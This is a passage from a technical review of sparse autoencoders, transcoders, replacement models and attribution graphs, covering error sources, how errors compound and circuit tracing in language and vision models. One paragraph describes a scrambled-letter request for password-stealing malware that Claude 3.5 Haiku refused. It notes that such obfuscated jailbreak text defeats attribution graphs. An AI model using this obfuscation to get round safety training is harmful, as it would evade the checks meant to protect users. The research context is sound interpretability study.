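The sum contains the absent features, each weighted by its strength $w_i$. $\text{Dense}(x)$ is the part of the activation that is not a sparse sum of features, and $\text{Introduced}(x)$ is the error the SAE makes on features it has learned. They suspect that the linear error consists mostly of absent features and dense structure, and that the nonlinear error consists mostly of introduced error.

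They tested this on artificial activations, made by treating one SAE's reconstructions as if they were real activations. They added random noise to the input to represent dense structure, and to the output to represent introduced error. Their estimates of the two closely followed the amounts added, with correlations of 0.98 and 0.90. But the method didn't work as expected on sums of random directions, even without noise. The linear and nonlinear errors are measured, but attributing them to these three sources is still a conjecture.

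The term "nonlinear" describes how the error depends on the activation, and does not imply that the model has nonlinear features. Suppose that every activation is the sum of two perpendicular features whose strengths vary independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, and that an otherwise perfect SAE may use only one feature at a time. It keeps the stronger feature and drops the weaker, so the error switches between the two directions. The best linear map from the activation predicts only 37.5% of the error's variance, and the other 62.5% counts as nonlinear. If the SAE could use both features at once, there would be no error.

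Something similar could explain why the nonlinear error in real SAEs falls as L0 rises but not as width increases. If Chanin and Garriga-Alonso are right that a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B needs an L0 of around 200 or more, an SAE limited to 60 features has to leave many out on every token, and a wider dictionary with the same limit would still leave out most of them.

### Are the errors unusually harmful?

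In early 2024, a simple experiment suggested that SAE errors were worse than their size implied. Gurnee (2024), in *SAE reconstruction errors are empirically pathological*, replaced activations in GPT2-small with reconstructions and compared the effect with that of random vectors at the same distance from the original. He measured the effect by KL divergence,

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\Vert\, Q) = \sum_t P(t) \ln \frac{P(t)}{Q(t)},$$

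where $P$ and $Q$ are the model's probabilities for the next token $t$ before and after the replacement. It is zero if nothing changes.

For the residual stream, the reconstructions caused 2.2 to 4.5 times as much divergence as the random vectors. Changing only the length of the activation had almost no effect, so shrinkage was not the cause. The gap persisted when Gurnee replaced a single token's activation, so it did not come mainly from errors accumulating over the text. Many reconstructions were no worse than a random vector, but many others were far worse. Rare tokens were no more affected than common ones. For SAEs on attention outputs, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7.

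One possible explanation Gurnee listed is that random error is a bad baseline. Activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and a random vector spreads its length evenly over all of them. GPT2-small's residual stream has 768 dimensions, so a random error typically puts only about $1/\sqrt{768}$, or 4%, of its length along any one direction the model uses. One commenter on his post argued that this could even be a point in favour of SAEs, because if the learned directions are ones the model uses, getting their strengths slightly wrong should do more harm than adding random noise.

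Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, repeated the experiment with a better baseline. An earlier attempt had moved the activation towards a randomly generated one, which also subtracted some of the original activation and was harmful in itself. Lee and Heimersheim instead moved it in the direction of the difference between two random vectors with the same covariance as real activations. These changes were generally about as harmful as SAE errors of the same size. The match was close at layer 6 for every L0 they tried, but varied considerably at other layers.

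Engels and colleagues summarize the follow-up work by saying that the effect disappears, which is slightly stronger than this evidence supports. The better baseline removes the need for a special explanation of why SAE errors are so harmful. The errors are still harmful, though, because changes that resemble the ordinary variation between activations also affect the model's predictions.

Training can also move the error to places where it matters less. Lee and Heimersheim tested SAEs trained to preserve the model's output instead of only the activation. These SAEs had large squared errors, but the errors changed the model's predictions little until the researchers scaled them well beyond their usual length.

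### Missing features and poor encoders

The simplest explanation of the remainder is that the dictionaries are too small. Templeton and colleagues found that Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough, but their dictionary of 34 million features had a feature for only about 60% of them. Each missing feature adds little to the average error because most text doesn't mention that borough, but many such omissions could add up.

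If missing features are the problem, an SAE should do better when it has fewer subjects to cover. In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) trained SAEs only on medical questions and answers, using layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and compared them with general Gemma Scope SAEs of the same widths. The medical SAEs consistently explained about 15 to 20% more variance and had a smaller linear error. The error that remained was more purely nonlinear, as one would expect if the linear error consists largely of missing features.

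About 183,000 of the 195,000 training examples also came from a single collection of entrance-exam questions, all converted to a uniform format, so some of the gain may come from learning that format. O'Neill and colleagues also conclude that a reasonably sized SAE can learn all the features a domain requires, but that claim is too strong when a nonlinear remainder is still unexplained.

Another possibility is that the dictionary already has the right features but the encoder chooses them badly. Engels and colleagues replaced the encoder with a slower search for a better combination of the same number of features. This lowered the total unexplained variance by 3 to 5% and left the nonlinear error almost unchanged. A weak encoder is therefore probably not the main cause, at least if the decoder's directions are right. The test kept the original decoder, so it can't rule out bad directions.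 A decoder trained at too low an L0 may have mixed several features into one.

Some of the nonlinear error may also be predictable from other parts of the model. Engels and colleagues predicted the error at layer 20 from SAE reconstructions of the previous layer's residual stream and of the attention and MLP outputs added to it. Each reconstruction predicted 4% to 14% of the nonlinear error and 6% to 10% of the total error. This helps trace a computation, but most of the error remained unpredicted.

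### Dense and multidimensional structure

SAEs are built on the assumption that most features are inactive most of the time. But some information, such as a token's position in the text, is relevant to nearly every token. Gurnee notes that GPT2-small's position vectors span about 20 dimensions, so describing position accurately takes about 20 active features. An SAE with an L0 of 60 would use a third of its active features for position alone.

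SAEs learn some dense features, which are active on 10% to 50% of tokens, and many researchers suspected that these were faults of training. To test this, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, removed the subspace spanned by the dense features from the activations of Gemma 2 2B. A new SAE trained on the result learned very few dense features. When they instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of sparse features, dense features appeared as before. The density therefore comes from the model's activations.

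Many dense features come in pairs that point in opposite directions. Because feature activations can't be negative, the SAE needs two features to represent a quantity that can be positive or negative. Sun and colleagues identified what some dense features do. Some track the distance from the start of a sentence, and others activate more on words beginning with a particular letter. One pair tracks the model's uncertainty about the next token, and removing the pair's directions changes that uncertainty.

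So a dense feature can be readable, but another group of dense features is harder to describe because their meaning seems to change with the text. One pair of these features distinguishes facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one passage, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues used such pairs to steer the model's writing, then had a language model compare the results with examples of each feature. It called 2 to 5% of cases unclear when the examples came from the same passage, and 53 to 80% when they came from other passages. A single description would miss what such a feature does, although Sun and colleagues can't rule out that it has one abstract meaning nobody has recognized.

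These findings show that dense structure exists, but not that it makes up the error vector, since the SAE had already learned these features. Delisle and Tan tested one dense direction more directly. They removed the dominant direction from the activations, trained an SAE on what was left and then added the direction back to the reconstruction. This reduced the error outside that direction by 33.9% in Qwen-2.5-7B, but by only 0.8 to 4.9% in the other models they tested, so in those models this direction accounts for little of the remainder.

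Forcing that direction into the sparse dictionary also made the features less reliable, because each SAE represented it with dozens of features that differed between training runs. In GPT-2, on average 47 of the 50 features whose removal did the most damage had no match in another run. This complicates the earlier finding by Gerasimov and colleagues that stable features account for most of what matters. When the direction was handled separately, 73 to 99.5% of the top 50 features recurred across runs in the affected models.

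Structure with several dimensions need not be dense. Earlier work by Engels and others found circular representations in Mistral and Llama models. A sparse dictionary can approximate a circle with evenly spaced directions. With 12 directions and one active at a time, the worst squared error is $\sin^2 15^\circ$, or about 6.7% of the squared length. With 24 directions it falls to 1.7%, and if two neighbouring directions can be active at once, it is zero. This is why Shi and colleagues say that curvature alone does not establish a permanent error. However, the dictionary splits one circle into a dozen or more features, each describing a small arc. Shi and colleagues also describe dense structure as a proposed explanation for the remainder, which no one has confirmed by identifying the features in it.

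### Noise, and what survives compression

The remainder as a whole can't be unstructured noise, because much of it is predictable, both parts affect the loss, and even the nonlinear part contains patterns that another SAE can learn. But some of it may be noise that needs no explanation, as Gao and colleagues suggested for part of theirs, and this is hard to rule out for any particular portion. In the discussion of Gurnee's post, another commenter questioned whether an SAE should preserve every small change in the probabilities of unlikely tokens, since some of these changes may be noise.

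Reconstructions with the same amount of error can also lose different information. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (Deshpande, 2026) gives a minimal example with two activations, $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$. One reconstruction changes the first to $(1.5, 0)$, and another changes the second to $(0, 1.5)$. Both have a squared error of 0.25 and use one feature per activation, but each distorts what a linear readout can recover about a different coordinate and leaves the other intact.

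Deshpande added this distortion to the training loss. The method fits the best linear readouts to the original activations and to the reconstructions, then penalizes differences between their predictions. On GPT-2 small, this reduced the distortion by 10.6 to 11.4% in three pairs of training runs, with the same limit on active features and slightly lower squared error. Ordinary training had therefore lost some information that could have been kept at the same level of sparsity.

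The benefit was limited. The new SAEs changed the model's predictions on ordinary text slightly less, but they were 0.9 to 2.4 percentage points less accurate on a task where the model must choose the right person's name to complete a sentence. In one test on Pythia-160M, they also made concepts no easier to detect from a handful of features. An SAE can preserve information that a newly fitted readout can recover without preserving how the existing model uses it.

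### Which costs are permanent

Missing features are in principle a temporary problem, because a larger or more specialized dictionary can add them. In practice, there may be so many rare features that general-purpose dictionaries never cover them all, and a dictionary trained on a single domain loses coverage of the others. Errors from a poor encoder or a badly trained decoder are also temporary, and reducing them need not make the features harder to interpret.

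Dense structure is a permanent problem only if the whole description has to be sparse. Engels and colleagues suggest adding a small dense channel to SAEs alongside the features, similar to a transcoder's skip connection. This would improve fidelity without raising L0, but someone would still have to interpret the channel, which could be easy if it encodes token position but hard if its meaning changes between passages.

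The part of the error caused by the limit on active features is the most likely to be permanent. Raising L0 reduces it but leaves the reader with more features per token. The nonlinear error may come from this limit, since it falls when L0 rises and barely changes with width in the middle layers. But bad decoder directions could produce much the same pattern, and no experiment so far has separated the two explanations.

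## Running a model with its parts replaced

Most of the fidelity results so far come from putting one dictionary into one layer. A replacement model replaces all the MLPs with transcoders at once, so each transcoder's input contains the errors of the earlier ones.

### How errors compound

Let $x^{\ell}$ be the residual stream at layer $\ell$ of the original model and $\tilde{x}^{\ell}$ the residual stream at the same place in the replacement model. Leaving attention aside, the original adds $\text{MLP}(x^{\ell})$ at this layer and the replacement adds $\text{TC}(\tilde{x}^{\ell})$. The gap between the two models, $\delta^{\ell} = \tilde{x}^{\ell} - x^{\ell}$, then becomes

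$$\delta^{\ell+1} = \delta^{\ell} + \big[\text{TC}(\tilde{x}^{\ell}) - \text{TC}(x^{\ell})\big] - e^{\ell}, \qquad e^{\ell} = \text{MLP}(x^{\ell}) - \text{TC}(x^{\ell}).$$

Training on the original model's activations makes $e^{\ell}$ small but does not control the term in brackets, which is the transcoder's response to the error already in its input. Attention adds another term of this kind, since each token takes in information from other tokens whose activations have also changed. In a CLT, a feature that wrongly becomes active also adds its error to every later layer.

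Suppose each of 17 layers adds an error of length 1. If the errors point in unrelated directions and later layers don't change them, the final gap between the replacement model and the original has a length of about $\sqrt{17} \approx 4$. If they all point the same way, it is 17. If each layer also enlarges the gap from earlier layers by 10%, it is $(1.1^{17} - 1)/0.1 \approx 41$. Each layer's own error is the same in all three cases, so distinguishing them requires running the whole replacement model, not just measuring reconstruction scores.

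### The 50% result

Ameisen and colleagues ran their 18-layer model with its 17 MLPs (the first layer has none) replaced by a cross-layer transcoder (CLT). They let attention run normally and added no error terms. With their largest CLT, which has 10 million features, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of prompts, although the CLT's normalized reconstruction error was only 11.5%.

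The prompts came from a random sample of an open dataset of text like that used in pretraining. The sample was then limited to prompts where the original model predicted the next token correctly but with less than 80% confidence, which excluded tokens that were too easy to be interesting. The replacement model was wrong on half of the remaining prompts, all of which the original model had predicted correctly.

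The model's top prediction is also unusually easy to change on these prompts. If the original model gives its top token a probability of 45% and the runner-up 35%, a change of $\ln(0.45/0.35) \approx 0.25$ in the difference between their logits (the scores that the model converts into probabilities) is enough to swap them. With probabilities of 95% and 2%, the change must be about 3.9. Ordinary text contains many near-certain tokens, so the match rate on unfiltered text would probably be higher. However, a match means only that the same token came first, and its probability may have changed a lot.

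Larger CLTs matched more often, and CLTs did better than PLTs when the researchers compared them by total number of features. They also tried a baseline without transcoders, keeping the model's own neurons but setting every activation below a threshold to zero. Strongly active neurons are easier to interpret, so raising the threshold trades fidelity for interpretability. Both kinds of transcoder did much better than the best thresholded neurons on reconstruction error, sparsity and automatic interpretability scores.

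Ameisen and colleagues call top-token agreement a "hard" test because a single error anywhere in the computation can ruin the result. With 50% agreement, the replacement model is a poor substitute for the original, even with a large dictionary, but this doesn't mean that the CLT misses half of the model's mechanisms.

### Replacing the MLPs of a vision model

*Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues, 2026) shows more clearly where the damage comes from. The researchers replaced the MLPs of CLIP, a model that classifies an image by finding the class name that fits it best. CLIP's vision transformer treats patches of the image as tokens and adds a summary token, from which it computes the final answer. The researchers added no error terms and let each layer's errors pass on to the next. They don't mention freezing attention.

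They replaced progressively more of the 12 MLPs, starting from the last layer. The table gives the percentage of images classified correctly by ViT-B/32, one of the two versions they tested, with 128 active features per token in each layer.

| MLPs replaced | CIFAR-100, CLT | CIFAR-100, PLT | ImageNet-100, CLT | ImageNet-100, PLT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.65 | 61.65 | 80.42 | 80.42 |
| Last 2 | 61.20 | 61.48 | 80.58 | 80.74 |
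| Last 5 | 62.08 | 61.10 | 80.44 | 80.02 |
| Last 9 | 54.84 | 56.16 | 75.36 | 76.54 |
| All 12 | 51.12 | 53.89 | 68.90 | 70.10 |

The size of the error at each layer doesn't explain this pattern. On CIFAR-100, reconstruction was worst around the eighth to tenth layers, where the CLT explained about 86% of the variance, yet replacing the last five MLPs did no harm. Reconstruction was almost perfect in the earliest layers, but replacing the first three MLPs as well lowered accuracy by a further 3.7 percentage points. Errors in early layers pass through more of the network before they reach the output. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal found a similar difference between early and late layers in Llama-3-8B, though they replaced activations at only one layer at a time.

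PLTs did slightly better than CLTs when all 12 MLPs were replaced, the reverse of the result for the 18-layer language model. The advantage of CLTs in full replacement may therefore depend on the model or the training.

When the researchers replaced all 12 MLPs for the summary token only, accuracy stayed at the original level (61.74% on CIFAR-100). They suggest this is because the summary token draws on many layers, so it is less sensitive to errors in any one of them. A simpler explanation is that the image patches still run through the original MLPs, so attention gives the summary token undamaged information at every layer. Replacing the MLPs for the summary token only is therefore a much weaker test than replacing them for all tokens.

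Replacing every MLP can leave accuracy close to the original model's. On ViT-B/16, which uses smaller patches, a JumpReLU CLT that explained 95% of the variance on ImageNet-100 lowered accuracy from 84.3% to 83.1% when it replaced every MLP. A CLT that explained 91% lowered it to 70.8%. A small difference in variance explained can therefore lead to a large difference in accuracy once errors pass through 12 layers. However, the second CLT used a different activation function with a fixed limit of 128 features, so the first may have done better partly by using more features.

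Accuracy can also fall less than agreement, because the replacement can get some images right that the original got wrong. The fall from 61.65% to 51.12% shows that the answer changed on at least 10.5% of images. The model also chooses among far fewer options than a language model does, and Chatzoudis and colleagues trained separate CLTs for each collection of images. None of these percentages is therefore directly comparable with the 50% for the language model.

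### Building a local replacement model

Ameisen and colleagues wanted to understand the original model, and they judged that the replacement model differed from it too much for that purpose. They therefore built a local replacement model, in three steps, for each prompt they studied.

1. Fix a prompt and run the original model on it once. Record its attention patterns, which determine how much each token takes from each earlier token, and the output $y^{\ell}$ of every MLP. Also record the denominators used in normalization, the operation that rescales a vector before each sublayer.
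2. Freeze the attention patterns and the denominators at their recorded values. Attention can still move information between tokens, but the amounts no longer depend on what the tokens contain.
3. Replace each MLP with the transcoder's output $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ plus the error $e^{\ell} = y^{\ell} - \hat{y}^{\ell}$. Compute this error on the original model's activations and then hold it constant.

The second step makes the connections between features linear. Normalization subtracts a vector's mean and divides by a measure of its spread. *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026), which uses the same construction for an image generator, points out that subtracting the mean is already linear, so only the denominator needs to be frozen. If attention is also frozen, the only remaining nonlinearities are the thresholds that determine which features are active.

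The local replacement model reproduces the original's output exactly, and one can prove this layer by layer. Both models start from the same token vectors. Suppose their residual streams are still identical when they reach layer $\ell$. The frozen attention then gives the same output in both, and the transcoder has the same inputs as when the error was recorded. It therefore produces the same $\hat{y}^{\ell}$, and the MLP's replacement adds

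$$\hat{y}^{\ell} + e^{\ell} = \hat{y}^{\ell} + (y^{\ell} - \hat{y}^{\ell}) = y^{\ell},$$

which is exactly what the original MLP adds. The streams are still identical at the next layer, and so on up to the output.

The proof holds regardless of the transcoder's quality. If a transcoder always outputs zero, its error is $e^{\ell} = y^{\ell}$, the entire output of the MLP. The local replacement model still matches the original on every token of the prompt, even though no features are active and none of the MLPs' computation is explained. A transcoder with random weights would also produce an exact match. The match is therefore no evidence that the features describe the model's computation, and fidelity figures that include error terms need to be interpreted differently from the 50% figure.

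### Reading the other figures from 2026

*What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a study of how language models store and retrieve facts from past conversations, reports the highest agreement figure. Its replacement model for Qwen-3 0.6B, with a PLT for each of the 28 MLPs, agreed with the original's top token 98.7% of the time. For three larger Qwen-3 models, up to 14B, the figure was 97.3% or 98.7%. The researchers tested 50 prompts for each of three memory tasks and compared one token per prompt, just after a fixed opening such as the start of an "answer" field. So 98.7% corresponds to 148 matches out of 150, and 97.3% to 146.

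To trace circuits, Mao and colleagues build a local replacement model with error terms and frozen attention. They don't specify whether the agreement test used this version or one without error terms. In that test, the average KL divergence from the original's predictions was 0.0004 nats for the smallest model and at most 0.0026 for the others, whereas an SAE at a single layer of Gemma 2 2B raised prediction loss by 0.11 nats. Such a small difference after replacing every MLP would be surprising without error terms, although the fixed opening may have made the next token unusually easy to predict.

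With error terms included, rounding could explain the few mismatches. Mao and colleagues ran their models in a 16-bit number format that keeps two or three significant digits, so rounding can swap the order of two nearly tied tokens. Rounding matters enough that Mazur and colleagues store a separate correction for it in their attention layers.

Mao and colleagues found no features in the 0.6B model that clearly contributed to extracting facts or answering from memory, and they cite the 98.7% agreement to rule out poor transcoders as the reason. If the test behind that figure included error terms, agreement would have been nearly perfect with any transcoders, so the result can't rule out poor ones.

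Draye and colleagues report that their CLTs for GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B explained about 70 to 80% of the variance, with a replacement score of 0.8 and a completeness score of 0.95. The two scores measure how much of an attribution graph runs through features instead of error nodes, with attention frozen. They are useful because the exact match can't provide this information, but they don't measure how often the model would choose the same token without error terms, so the library's results don't replicate the 50% or improve on it.

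Mazur and colleagues studied FLUX.1[schnell], which generates an image by removing noise in four steps. They trained 32 transcoders, one each for the text and image MLPs in the first 16 blocks. Three more blocks of the same type and 38 blocks of another type keep their original computation. Their local replacement model applies to only one prompt and one denoising step, and it matches the original because it includes the transcoders' errors. When they changed features to see the effect on an image, they ran transcoders only in the MLPs that contained those features, so the resulting images don't show what happens when all 32 transcoders run together.

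| Study | Model | Error terms | Attention | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ameisen and colleagues | 18-layer research model | No | Runs normally | 50% top-token agreement on selected prompts |
| Chatzoudis and colleagues | CLIP ViT-B/32 | No | No freezing described | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 falls from 61.7% to 51.1% |
| Mao and colleagues | Qwen-3 0.6B | Unclear | Unclear | 98.7% top-token agreement after a fixed opening |
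| Draye and colleagues | GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B | Yes | Frozen | Replacement score 0.8, completeness 0.95 |
| Mazur and colleagues | FLUX.1[schnell], 32 MLPs | Yes | Frozen | Exact match by construction |

### What an exact match leaves open

Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which replaces a function near a point $a$ with a simpler one. The first-order version is

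$$f(x) \approx f(a) + f'(a)(x - a).$$

The approximation is exact at $a$, close to $f$ nearby and often badly wrong further away. Here $a$ corresponds to the prompt, and moving away from $a$ means changing the prompt or an activation inside the model.

The comparison slightly overstates what the error terms guarantee. A first-order Taylor approximation has the correct value and slope at $a$, while the error terms guarantee only the correct value. Suppose an MLP computes $x^2$ and its input on the prompt is $x = 3$. The table compares a Taylor approximation with three local replacements, each made of a transcoder plus a constant error.

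| | Value at 3 | Slope at 3 | Value at 3.1 | Value at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, $x^2$ | 9 | 6 | 9.61 | 16 |
| Taylor approximation, $9 + 6(x-3)$ | 9 | 6 | 9.6 | 15 |
| Transcoder $5x - 7$, error 1 | 9 | 5 | 9.5 | 14 |
| Transcoder $3x$, error 0 | 9 | 3 | 9.3 | 12 |
| Transcoder 0, error 9 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 9 |

All of them are exact at 3. The zero transcoder doesn't respond to changes. The transcoder $3x$ has no error at this input, but its slope is only half the true one, so it is less accurate near 3 than the transcoder with an error of 1. A small error on one prompt therefore doesn't guarantee that the transcoder responds correctly to a change.

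Training on varied text helps, because a transcoder with the wrong slope will usually have large errors on other inputs. In the example, $3x$ gives 12 instead of 16 when $x = 4$. But training doesn't compare slopes directly, and even a perfect transcoder wouldn't remove the discrepancy caused by frozen attention. Changing a word can change which earlier tokens the original model attends to, but the local replacement model's attention patterns stay fixed. Researchers have to disturb both models and compare the effects to find out whether they respond alike.

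The local replacement model also can't predict the original's output on a new prompt, because its attention patterns, denominators and errors all come from first running the original on that prompt. The full replacement model can make such predictions without the original's MLPs, so its 50% result is a real test of the transcoders.

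## Attribution graphs and their restriction to single prompts

An attribution graph traces one output token of a language model back through the features that contributed to it. Researchers build it from the local replacement model, whose attention patterns and error terms come from a single prompt, so the graph describes the computation on that prompt only.

### Nodes and edges

Ameisen and colleagues explain the method with an invented organisation. Given the text "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", their 18-layer model completes the acronym with "DAG". The graph for this completion has four kinds of nodes:

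- the tokens of the prompt
- the active features, with a separate node for each token on which a feature is active
- error nodes, which hold the part of an MLP's output that the transcoder failed to reconstruct
- the candidate output tokens

An edge from a source feature $s$ to a target $t$ has the weight

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activation on this prompt and $w_{s \to t}$ is the linear weight between the two. This weight adds up every route from what $s$ writes to what $t$ reads, either within the residual stream or through frozen attention heads. It leaves out routes through other features, which have edges of their own.

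The edge weights into a feature add up to its input before the threshold is applied. If three sources contribute 3, 1.5 and −1, the input is 3.5, and the feature is active if its threshold is below 3.5. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a path traced back to an error node stops there.

Three main routes lead to "DAG", starting from the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each goes through features that promote the word's initial in the right position, then features that promote "DAG" as a whole. Other features respond to being inside an acronym that begins with N. The word "National" has almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects which tokens the model attends to, and the graph holds attention fixed.

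### Scoring a graph

To find out how much of the computation runs through features, Ameisen and colleagues calculate each node's influence on the output. They take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. The strength of a path is the product of its rescaled edges, and a node's influence is the total strength of all its paths to the output. If $M$ is the matrix of rescaled edges, the sum over paths of every length is

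$$M + M^2 + M^3 + \dots = (I - M)^{-1} - I .$$

The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that starts at the prompt's tokens rather than at error nodes. Completeness is the average share of a node's input that does not come from error nodes, with nodes weighted by their influence.

Suppose the output takes 0.7 of its input from a feature $F$ and 0.3 from an error node, and $F$ takes 0.6 from a token and 0.4 from another error node. Then

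$$\text{replacement} = 0.7 \times 0.6 = 0.42, \qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{1 \times 0.7 + 0.7 \times 0.6}{1 + 0.7} \approx 0.66 .$$

Here the output node has a weight of 1, and $F$ has a weight of 0.7, which is its influence on the output. The pruning code that Ameisen and colleagues published weights each output node by the model's probability for that token. With a single output this makes no difference, because the weight of $F$ shrinks by the same factor as the output node's.

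Errors compound along a path in the replacement score but not in completeness. If 20% of every node's input came from errors, completeness would be 0.80 at any path length, while the replacement score would be 0.64 for two-step paths and 0.41 for four-step paths.

This helps make sense of a published comparison between CLTs and PLTs with 10 million features each, which used the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via". The model completes it with "telephone".

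| Dictionary | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| CLT | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| PLTs | 0.78 | 0.37 |

These scores come from one graph of each kind. Ameisen and colleagues also averaged the scores over 260 prompts, and moving from PLTs to CLTs again gave the biggest improvement. The nearly equal completeness scores suggest that errors make up about the same share of a typical node's input with either dictionary. Path length alone could explain the gap in replacement scores if paths had about two steps with the CLT and four with the PLTs, which is plausible because a CLT feature can write to many layers at once.

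Neither score measures whether the graph is correct. Both count an edge from a feature in full, even if nobody can interpret the feature or the original model has no such connection. The scores are also hard to optimise directly. When Draye and colleagues trained CLTs to maximise the replacement score, the results were unstable and noisy, so they minimise reconstruction error as a proxy.

### Trading coverage for readability

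Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. To make it readable, Ameisen and colleagues rank the nodes by influence and keep the top ones that together account for 80% of the total. They then keep the edges that account for 98% of the influence among the remaining nodes. This typically leaves 10% of the nodes and 0.2% of the edges.

The effect of different cut-offs has been published for the acronym of another invented name, the "International Advanced Security Group". The completeness scores count nodes removed by the cut-off as errors.

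| Influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Pruning from 236 nodes to 137 lowers completeness by 0.04, while pruning from 55 to 27 lowers it by 0.12, about ten times as much per node removed. Pruning trades coverage for readability with the dictionary held fixed. Unlike the sparsity penalty in training, it is reversible, since a reader who needs a missing node can restore it.

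Most published diagrams simplify the graph further by merging features into groups and omitting uninteresting ones, such as features that only indicate that the prompt is about maths. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately did not score these diagrams. Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, give scores for one example, in which Gemma 2 2B completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Their cut-off left 1,182 features in the graph. A person had selected 21 of these and sorted them into five groups, which gave a completeness score of 0.70 and a replacement score of 0.30. Their automatic method sorted 458 features into eight groups, with a completeness score of 0.83 and a replacement score of 0.53.

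The hand-made diagram therefore leaves out most of the influence, but its 21 features were well chosen. Birardi and Paulo took prompts about the other 49 states, suppressed the features for each state and amplified the ones for Dallas, Texas and Austin. The model switched its answer to Austin for 38 of the 49 states with the hand-picked features and for 40 with the automatic groups. Random features never switched the answer, and features chosen by influence alone switched it for at most 6 states. The experiment shows that the 21 features can control the answer, but not that they produce it unaided, because the researchers amplified them strongly and searched for the strength that worked best in each case.

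Graphs also grow with the length of the text. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, made them smaller by training an SAE on the average activation over a whole turn of a conversation. With 128 active features per token, an ordinary graph of a 351-token reply has about 45,000 feature nodes per layer, while a turn-averaged graph has 128. Turn-averaged features can also describe the reply as a whole. In one hand-picked example, the reply wrongly gave 95 as the highest number below 100 without the digit 9. Two turn-averaged features responded to incorrect answers, while the per-token features responded only to digits and numerical reasoning.

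The compact graph can't explain individual words. On single tokens, the turn-averaged SAE had a normalized error of 1.80, which is worse than the score of 1 for reconstructing every activation as zero. The ordinary SAE scored 0.16. Der and colleagues also trained a nested SAE, in which half the features learn to reconstruct the average, and its error was low on both averages (0.12) and tokens (0.17). An SAE can therefore represent whole turns and still reconstruct tokens well, but a graph that uses both kinds of features is large again.

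### Prompts on which graphs fail

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used attribution graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku. They developed the method themselves, and their rough judgment is that the graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They warn that their published cases are a biased sample of successes, and that even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

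Sometimes a graph is uninformative because the dictionary represents the prompt poorly. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku for password-stealing malware in words with scrambled letters, and Haiku refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace the refusal features back to anything in the request. They think the CLT performed poorly because the text was unlike its usual input. Attempts to get around a model's safety training often use strange text, so graphs may be particularly uninformative on some of the prompts that safety researchers most want to understand.

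In other cases, the important step happens in attention. Models complete "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally" by induction, a well-understood mechanism. An attention head finds the token that followed the earlier "Aunt" and copies it. Haiku's graph shows the earlier "Sally" promoting the output "Sally", but not why the model attended to the earlier one.

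Multiple-choice questions have the same problem. Haiku correctly chooses (B) when asked whether the Second World War ended in (A) 1776, (B) 1945 or (C) 1865. The graph traces this mainly to a feature on the tokens after "(B)", but doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as the right answer. Ameisen and colleagues looked further and found three features that respond to correct answers, then confirmed by intervention that they matter. How these features direct attention to the right option is still conjecture.

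### Explaining attention

A head's attention score depends on the product of two vectors, one from the token that is looking and one from the token it looks at. If $x$ and $x'$ are the residual streams at the two tokens and $W$ combines the head's weights, the score before normalization is $x^\top W x'$. Writing each residual stream as a sum of feature directions, $x = \sum_i a_i d_i$ and $x' = \sum_j a'_j d_j$, gives

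$$x^\top W x' = \sum_i \sum_j a_i\, a'_j \; d_i^\top W d_j .$$

Each term is the contribution of one pair of features. In the "Aunt Sally" example, the important pair would be a feature for the current word being "Aunt" and a feature at "Sally" for the previous word being "Aunt".

The difficulty is the number of feature pairs. With 100 active features at each token, one head has 10,000 terms for a single pair of tokens. Ameisen and colleagues add that the model may spread a single behaviour over several heads, in which case studying each head separately could mislead.

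Attempts to explain attention through features predate attribution graphs. Ameisen and colleagues mention earlier work that trained SAEs on attention outputs and multiplied their features through the heads' weights to explain attention patterns. Draye and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Kamath and others on attributing attention, but the library Draye and colleagues released in 2026 still freezes attention when it computes a graph, and they list attention as an important next step. Birardi and Paulo's graphs also freeze attention, although their interventions let it change. They think this mismatch may explain why some of their interventions failed.

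### Features that were inactive

A graph contains only the features that were active on the prompt, but a feature's absence can also be part of the explanation. In Haiku, "can't answer" features are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. An explanation of why the model answers a question about Michael Jordan therefore has to include the fact that the "can't answer" features stayed off. Ameisen and colleagues found these features by comparing prompts about Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin". This method requires researchers to guess which prompts to compare, while graphs are appealing because they can reveal mechanisms nobody expected.

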